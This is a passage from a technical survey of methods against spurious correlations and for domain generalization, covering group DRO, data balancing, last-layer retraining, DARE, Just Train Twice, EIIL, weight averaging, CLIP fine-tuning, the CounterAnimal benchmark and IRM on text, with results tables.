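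The reason is easiest to see if θ is 0 in the second domain. With very many dimensions, the learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Fitting an example from the first domain requires giving it a positive weight, which adds some of μ_s to the classifier, and nothing in the second domain cancels it. Some classifiers fit all the data and ignore μ_s, but no learner can tell them apart from the others using the data. Unless the second domain is tiny, the theorem requires its θ to be positive or close to zero, because the contributions of the two domains could cancel if the spurious correlation were clearly reversed there.

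The method that succeeds works in three steps:

1. Divide each domain's data into two halves.
2. On the first halves, fit one classifier per domain, w_1 and w_2.
3. On the second halves, find the combination v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 that best predicts the labels, provided that its average output for positive examples is the same in both domains.

Suppose θ is 1 in one domain and ½ in the other. Apart from noise, w_1 is μ_c + μ_s and w_2 is μ_c + ½μ_s. The combination w_2 − ½w_1 equals ½μ_c, so the spurious direction μ_s cancels. The last step fits only the two coefficients of this combination, far too few to memorize the data.

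In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO all improved on ERM when there were few dimensions. With many dimensions, they fitted the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, while the three-step method remained accurate. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues penalized the model for missing a larger share of positive examples on one background than on the other. With 1,000 or more features, the penalty had no effect on an ordinary linear classifier. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

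### Simple balancing against group DRO

If subsampling works so well, group DRO may be unnecessary. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with data balancing. They balanced either the classes or the groups, either by subsampling once before training or by drawing rare examples more often. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times. They chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

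| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

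Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, subsampling the groups averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. MultiNLI is also the only dataset on which the three methods that use group labels differ significantly. Negation words occur in only about 7% of its training pairs, so a model gains little by relying on them, but balancing the groups by subsampling discards about 96% of the pairs. Idrissi and colleagues think this loss outweighs the benefit of removing a mild correlation, which group DRO can correct more gently.

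Balancing the classes requires no group labels. Reweighting the classes improved on ERM by 2.7 points on average, but subsampling them did worse than ERM, possibly because it discarded some of the few examples in the rarest groups.

Subsampling the groups is also faster. One pass through the data took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. With weak weight decay and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting the groups lost 12. This is consistent with the memorization account, in which reweighting has no effect once a model fits all the training data.

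### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing the groups before training requires group labels for the whole training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need them only for a small separate set. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data by ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
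3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large.

In the two-bit example, suppose the network passes both bits to its last layer. ERM gives the digit a weight of 0.29 and colour a weight of 0.60. In data with equal groups, colour is unrelated to both the label and the digit, so the best weights are 0.5 for the digit and 0 for colour. With 100 such examples, the estimated weight on colour would typically be off by about 0.09, small enough that the sign of the output would follow the digit.

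Real networks have many more features, often more than the small dataset has examples. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Its strength is the only setting to tune. They took the balanced data from each dataset's validation set and averaged the weights from ten random balanced subsets to use more examples. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

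| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no data | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO on three datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. It lowers average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, five on CivilComments and less than one on MultiNLI. Retraining takes minutes because the network computes each image's features only once.

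The balanced data should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data for the last layer worked significantly worse. New data can be obtained by splitting the training set, as in Nguyen (2022), *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, which trains the representation on one part and retrains the classifier on the other. The paper reports that this compares well with group DRO. The method adds only one setting, the size of the split.

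### What ERM has learned

Since the rest of the network stays fixed, these results imply that ERM had already learned to recognize the birds and had only given the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for networks trained with different correlations between bird and background.

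| Training images | Original test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without images of waterbirds on land classified birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. But all of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds.

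A second experiment avoids this problem by training networks from scratch. Each image has an easy top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder bottom half that determines the label. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still worked well when the bottom half showed digits or items of clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in only 95% or 99% of training images, retraining worked almost perfectly for all three kinds of image. So a few counterexamples in training can be enough for a network to learn the harder feature.

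Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network had a more limited effect. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the original network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. The original features contained some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn.

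Kirichenko and colleagues also cite synthetic examples by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks fail to represent some predictive features at all, a problem that retraining the last layer cannot correct. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) and *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) therefore work on the features themselves. This may matter less on the usual datasets. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM's features were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

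### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion for new domains. They trained networks by ERM on datasets from DomainBed, froze the features, and then trained a new last layer on data that included the test domain, which domain generalization methods are not allowed to use. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the test domain included, although it was about five points lower on a few domains. Retraining the last layer this way did not work well on features from a network that had only been pretrained, so training on the other domains had made the features more useful.

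In practice, the learner has no data from the test domain. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) therefore tries to make the frozen features more comparable across domains:

1. Rescale the features in each training domain by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix there. Every feature then has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.
2. Train one linear classifier on the rescaled features from all domains. Require it to give every class the same probability at each domain's average feature vector.
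3. In the test domain, rescale the features by the average of the training domains' adjustments.

The requirement in the second step removes the effect of a domain's average, which is unknown for the test domain. CORAL also aligns means and covariances, but it does so by changing the representation, which may discard useful features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the lowest worst-case risk in their model if the shift to the test domain is restricted. The test domain's average may shift by any bounded amount in directions where the training averages already vary, but changes in new directions must have a small effect. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over each dataset's test domains. All the methods train only a linear classifier on the same ERM features.

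| Method | OfficeHome | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

DARE gains about three points on OfficeHome and two on DomainNet. On DomainNet, IRM was more than five points behind ERM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained whole networks, but it is two points ahead with fixed features. Some of IRM's earlier shortfall may therefore have come from the difficulty of training a large network with its penalty.

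These datasets do not contain a planted spurious attribute, and DARE is not designed to remove one. It assumes that the label depends on the adjusted features in the same way in every domain. In the two-bit example, both bits average zero in every domain, so the requirement in the second step has no effect. With squared error, DARE learns about the same weights as ERM.

### Inferring groups or domains from errors

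Often nobody has recorded the spurious attribute. Several methods then use the mistakes of a first model to guess which examples contradict it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the simplest version:

1. Train a model by ERM, but stop early so that it cannot memorize the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start on data in which each of these examples appears λ times.

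In the two-bit example, a first model that follows colour is wrong on the 15% of examples in which colour does not match the label. If λ is about 5.7, colour matches the label half the time in the new training data, and the second model learns the digit rule. Any λ between about 1.9 and 17 makes the digit a better predictor than colour. Above 17, colour is again the best single predictor, but its relationship to the label is reversed. As with IRM's penalty weight, one cannot find the right λ from accuracy on ordinary validation data.

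Liu and colleagues chose λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM, which closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which keeps a first model fixed and divides the training examples into two domains to maximize the IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model on these domains with IRM or group DRO.

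If the first model follows colour, the ideal division puts all examples whose colour matches their label in one domain and the rest in the other. The domains then have β = 0 and β = 1, a much stronger contrast than the original 0.1 and 0.2. The squared derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty for the ERM predictor add up to 0.54 instead of 0.0036, so a far smaller penalty weight is enough to exclude that predictor. Creager and colleagues report that IRM worked better on Colored MNIST with inferred domains than with the original ones. On Waterbirds, the method improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ERM.

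They found no benefit from updating the division while training the final model. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) instead alternates between updating the division and training the model, so that what the model learns about invariant features can improve the division.

### Why errors alone are not enough

All these methods depend on the first model relying on the spurious attribute. Pooled data cannot confirm that it does, since either bit could be the spurious one. Lin and colleagues tested this with a second version of Colored MNIST, built from the reversed two-bit example. In this version, colour is the stable bit, and the digit agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

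| Method | Digit stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM with the true domains | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |

EIIL matches IRM on the original dataset, Colored MNIST, but fails on the new one, where it discards colour and keeps the digit. Its success on Colored MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one, which is true there.

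Assigning each example to a domain separately can also put all positive labels in one domain and all negative labels in the other. Both the colour and the digit then look as unstable as possible. Lin and colleagues prove that their method would fail if it could divide the data by label or one example at a time. They therefore let it divide the data using only additional information, such as the time or place of a photograph, and look for the division that makes the current features appear least stable.

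This works, under some technical assumptions, if the additional information meets two conditions. First, it must not help to predict the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, it must be possible to use the information to divide the data into groups between which that feature's relation to the label differs. Both conditions are also necessary. In the two-bit example, the date of each picture would be enough if colour became less reliable over time but the digit did not.

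One test was to predict whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling when the training data linked smiling to gender. ERM had a worst accuracy of 47.6%. The new method did no better than ERM with one other recorded attribute as additional information, but it reached 67.3% with seven, such as age and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. In another test, on types of land cover in Africa, location worked better than climate data as the additional information (66.1% accuracy against 62.5%). Climate helps to predict land cover, so it violates the first condition.

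### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by also selecting every model by average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the same four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
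|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes reweighted | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Groups subsampled | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM chosen with group labels beats group DRO chosen without them by almost eight points, so in these experiments group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one. Just Train Twice has almost no advantage over ERM when both use validation group labels, and it does worse than ERM when neither uses them. Its reported gain of 16.2 points may therefore depend a good deal on how well the ERM baseline was tuned.

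Published ERM scores vary widely for the same reason. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 46.9% in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, who did not use group labels to choose its settings, and 79.7% in those by Idrissi and colleagues, who did. Last-layer retraining beats the first figure by 41 points and the second by less than nine. The two studies also differ in other ways, but a gain over ERM means little unless the reader knows how ERM's settings were chosen.

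Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has data with group labels should use them to train part of the model, not only to tune it. This favours last-layer retraining over Just Train Twice, since both need a validation set with group labels but Just Train Twice uses it only for tuning.

### Generated backgrounds

Subsampling removes a correlation by discarding common examples, but image generators now make it possible to add rare ones instead. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses existing models to find and cut out the object in each training image, then generates four versions with different backgrounds, such as a lake or a forest. The first round of training makes the network give versions of the same object similar features. The second trains it to predict the labels, at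 first with equal weight on every group and then with group DRO.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. MetaShift and NICO++ are collections of photographs in which objects appear in different contexts.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
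| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the new method performs about as well as last-layer retraining, which takes far less computation and needs no group labels for the training data. On MetaShift it is about nine points better than last-layer retraining, although another image-generating method, which recombines parts of existing images, reached 78.3%. The generated images alone do not explain the Waterbirds result, since accuracy without the first round of training fell to 89.6%, below that of group DRO on the original images.

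Unlike reweighting and subsampling, generating backgrounds can add combinations that are missing from the training data, such as waterbirds on land. But it requires knowing in advance that the background is the spurious attribute, and the object has to be easy to separate from it. Yadav and colleagues also note that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated images.

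## Large pretrained models, 2021–2026

A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably been trained on pictures of cows on beaches as well as in pastures. Starting from such a network might therefore solve part of the problem before training on the labelled domains begins. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and its training pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with a sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of a cow", and choosing the label whose sentence has the closest vector.

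Someone with labelled data from several domains will usually want to train the network further on them. This can make the features worse.

### How fine-tuning damages useful features

Two common ways to adapt a pretrained network are fine-tuning, which changes all its weights, and linear probing, which freezes the representation and trains only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on new domains even when it does better on familiar ones.

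For example, suppose the correct output is 2x1 + 2x2, and pretraining has produced the single feature x1 + x2. The right classifier multiplies this feature by 2. In the training data, however, x2 is always 0.

- Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 and is right for every input.
- Fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and changes the feature at the same time. Only x1 affects the training loss, so its weight in the feature grows from 1 to 1.60, while the weight of x2 stays at 1. With small steps, the multiplier stops at 1.25, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2 already fits the training data. The model's output is then 2x1 + 1.25x2.

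Stopping early would not help, since the multiplier never exceeds 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks, with a lower bound on the error that holds throughout fine-tuning. As a remedy, they suggest linear probing before fine-tuning. In the example, fine-tuning would then start with the correct multiplier and change nothing.

The experiments tested the three procedures on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP and other pretrained networks. Each model had one training domain. The table gives accuracy in percent.

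| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training (average) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Ten shifted test sets (average) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, collected much like the training data | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. It was less accurate on the two that closely resemble the training distribution, where adapting the features helps and does little harm. Even when Kumar and colleagues used test data to choose the learning rate and stopping time, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features slightly more for images from the training distribution than for shifted ones (0.0188 against 0.0167), as the theory predicts.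 When linear probing preceded fine-tuning, the features moved about a twentieth as far.

The theory concerns diversity shift, where inputs differ from anything in the training data. It gives no guarantee against a reversed correlation. If a frozen network passes both bits of the two-bit example to its last layer, linear probing on the pooled training domains learns the same weights as ERM, 0.29 for the digit and 0.60 for colour. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) similarly found in practice that training a linear head on ImageNet over frozen CLIP features significantly reduced the model's robustness to the loss of common spurious cues, relative to its overall accuracy.

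### Averaging weights

Another way to limit the damage is to average the weights of several versions of the network. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average versions from a single ERM run:

1. Train by ERM and monitor the loss on validation data from the training domains.
2. Start averaging when this loss stops falling, and include the weights from every training step.
3. Stop when the loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its level at the start of averaging.

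With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM results and 64.5% for CORAL. Longer training on DomainNet explains some of the difference, because ERM reached 64.2% when Cha and colleagues reran it with three times as many steps on that dataset. The remaining gain of 2.7 points is large for DomainBed. Adding CORAL to SWAD raised the average to 67.3%.

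Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flat minima, regions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. If a new domain shifts the loss surface a little, the loss should rise less for a model in the middle of a flat region than for one at its edge. They prove that the test error is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights, plus a term for the distance between domains and one for the limited sample. The proof assumes that all domains share one rule for labelling inputs, so it does not cover the two-bit example.

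Experiments by Cha and colleagues raise doubts that flatness fully explains SWAD's results. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also looks for flat minima, averaged 64.5%, and combining it with SWAD gave 65.5%, less than SWAD alone. They suspect that SAM makes the versions of the model that SWAD averages too similar, which suggests that variety among those versions matters too.

Later methods average more varied models. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) averages models from 20 to 60 separate training runs. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes WiSE-FT as averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original CLIP weights.

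Whether averaging helps against a spurious attribute depends on which models are averaged. In the two-bit example, averaging several linear classifiers that all follow colour gives another classifier that follows colour. If the pretrained classifier instead outputs half the digit bit and ignores colour, averaging it equally with the ERM classifier gives a weight of about 0.40 on the digit and 0.30 on colour. The output then has the sign of the digit bit and is wrong on only 25% of the test examples. If pretraining also favoured colour, the average would be no better than ERM. SWAD, which does not include the pretrained weights in its average, raised accuracy only from 8.7% to 11.8% on an ImageNet test of reliance on backgrounds.

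### Did pretraining already cover the test domain?

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues asked in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) whether newer methods generalize better or only preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. They started every method from the same version of CLIP, trained on 400 million web images, and tested each method on the same five datasets as SWAD.

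They also divided the test images by an alignment score, the cosine similarity before fine-tuning between the vectors of an image and its correct label. A score of at least 0.21 counted as high. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, which often had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets. MPA averages weights from a fixed point in training onwards. MIRO penalizes features that lose information about CLIP's original ones. CLIPood averages in the original weights and uses CLIP's text vectors in its loss.

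| Method | All images | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 66.3 | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP six points worse than no fine-tuning. CORAL, the best method in the original DomainBed comparison, did not help, which fits the warning in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that forcing domain invariance on CLIP can make it forget what it learned in pretraining. Linear probing before fine-tuning gained less than one point over ERM here, compared with almost ten in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. Methods that keep the model's weights or features close to the original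 ones did best.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalize. The alignment score predicts accuracy after fine-tuning better than an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data does. But it also comes close to measuring how easy an image is, since even models trained on the test domain are 15 points less accurate on the low-alignment images. CLIPood's gain over zero-shot CLIP was larger on these images (9.0 points) than on the others (5.7), so fine-tuning seems to add something, although much more remains to be learned.

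On Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap images, zero-shot CLIP scored 33.2% and CLIPood 58.5%, while a model whose training data included the test location reached 92.4%.

A more direct test is to remove a domain from the pretraining data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) did this for renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions, and applied them to 200 million images, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the two, all the same size, and tested it on cleaned versions of standard datasets.

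| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. CLIP still generalized well in an earlier study that removed only images closely resembling the test images, probably because at least 11 million renditions remained in the training data.

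Natural images did help with recognizing renditions, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The experiment used only one fairly small network and one pair of domains, but it is strong evidence that CLIP's success on sketches comes largely from training on sketches. This is no drawback for users, because broad pretraining data are a practical way to prepare for new domains. But accuracy on sketches is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a domain that the web does not cover, such as images from a new kind of microscope.

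### Spurious backgrounds in image-text models

Web data can contain every kind of background and still have spurious correlations, for example if most photographs of polar bears show snow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset to look for such correlations. They collected recent photographs of animals from the nature website iNaturalist, removed poor ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they measured the zero-shot accuracy of one CLIP model on every background. If accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they used the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. The dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

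The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of this model and some others when classifying images using the 1,000 ImageNet labels. ViT-B, L and bigG are networks listed from smallest to largest. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of 400 million and 2 billion web images, and DataComp-1B is a more carefully filtered collection.

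| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
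| ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Five times as much data from the same source made almost no difference, while larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop. But the benefit of network size depends on the measure. Across the three LAION-2B models, the drop falls from 20 points to 10.6, but the error on hard photographs stays between 1.7 and 1.9 times the error on easy ones. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for a measure that accounts for overall accuracy.

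They also conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. This comparison favours the ImageNet models, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs went into the hard group. The best CLIP models differ little from ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. ConvNeXt-L, for instance, is less than two points ahead of the DataComp model on the hard ones. *From What to How* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with other test images, finding CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones.

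The background may not explain the whole drop either. An animal in a tree could be harder to see than one against the sky. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the gaps do not come from background cues alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that a model's accuracy, high or low, does not prove whether it relies on the object or the background. It introduces COVAR, a dataset of controlled image variants, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

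Older datasets avoid part of this problem. Waterbirds, for example, pastes its birds onto backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that zero-shot CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned this sensitivity to background from its web training data. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP classified images as crabs or spiders and correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on a beach.

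Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one invariant and one spurious feature, CLIP's training objective leads it to associate captions with backgrounds if the two are strongly correlated. They also fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of its images. CLIP's objective gave no notable advantage over ordinary training even when the captions named the colour, so describing the spurious attribute in words was not enough to make the model ignore it.

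Researchers still use CounterAnimal in 2026. *SwordBench* (2026) includes it in a test of methods that change a model's behaviour by editing its image representations. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns it into a harder task, in which each animal appears on only one background in training and the pairings are swapped in most of the test set. The background then predicts the training labels as well as the animal does, so success depends on which of the two is easier to learn from the pretrained features.

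Wang and colleagues also tested two models that connect CLIP to a language model, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. With 20 candidate labels, MiniGPT-4's accuracy dropped by 8.3 points from only 48.0% on the easy photographs, and LLaVA-1.5's dropped by 10.0 points from only 40.1%. Both models are far weaker than the multimodal models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how large the problem is now. The finding that more data of the same kind does not remove a correlation is more likely to last, because it depends on the data rather than the particular model.

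### Invariant risk minimization on text

If pretrained features contain both invariant and spurious information, the remaining task is to choose between them. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM can do this for text. They froze DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters that encodes each text as 768 numbers, and trained a single linear layer on its output, either by ERM or with the IRMv1 penalty.

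Earlier results on text had been weak. IRM did not consistently outperform ERM on the WILDS datasets. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, who used MultiNLI's text genres as domains and found limited benefits from IRM. As the method's definition would suggest, IRM did better when the researchers built the domains so that a known bias was more common in one than in another. If negation words predict "contradiction" equally well in fiction and in telephone conversations, the negation shortcut satisfies IRM's constraint.

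Grunenwald and colleagues therefore built two training domains in which a shortcut varies in strength, and a test domain in which it is reversed. They compared three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- **The label produces it.** A word such as "moon" or "sun" appears before common words like "the" and "of". It matches the label in 70% of the texts in one domain, 90% in the other and none at test. The training labels have 20% noise. This is close to the design of Colored MNIST.
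- **A hidden variable affects both.** The hidden variable changes some of the labels and also determines the inserted word. The word misreports the hidden variable 1% of the time in one domain, 10% in the other and always at test.
- **Selection produces it.** The researchers keep only some of the texts, so that an existing property, such as length, fits the label in 70% or 90% of cases. At test it never does.

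The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article belongs to, and whether an IMDB film description is of a thriller or a romance. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. "Familiar" means validation data with the same shortcut as the training data.

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, familiar | IRM, familiar | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
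|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the label | Reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| From the label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| From the label | Films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | Reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Hidden variable | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Hidden variable | Films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
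| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine cases, IRM did better than ERM when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but worse on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRM even worked on the film descriptions, where Grunenwald and colleagues regard the genre as the cause of the text. They kept the two genres equally common in every domain, and note that a change in label frequencies would conflict with IRM's constraint. They add that IRM fails if the hidden variable's influence on the label varies between domains, because there is then no stable relation to find.

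The way λ was chosen weakens the result somewhat. Grunenwald and colleagues tried four values between 50 and 125 and chose 100 based on accuracy on reversed data, which a user would not have. Choosing by accuracy on familiar data would have favoured ERM in every case. But for shortcuts from the label or from selection, most of the values tried beat ERM by a wide margin, so the exact choice mattered little.

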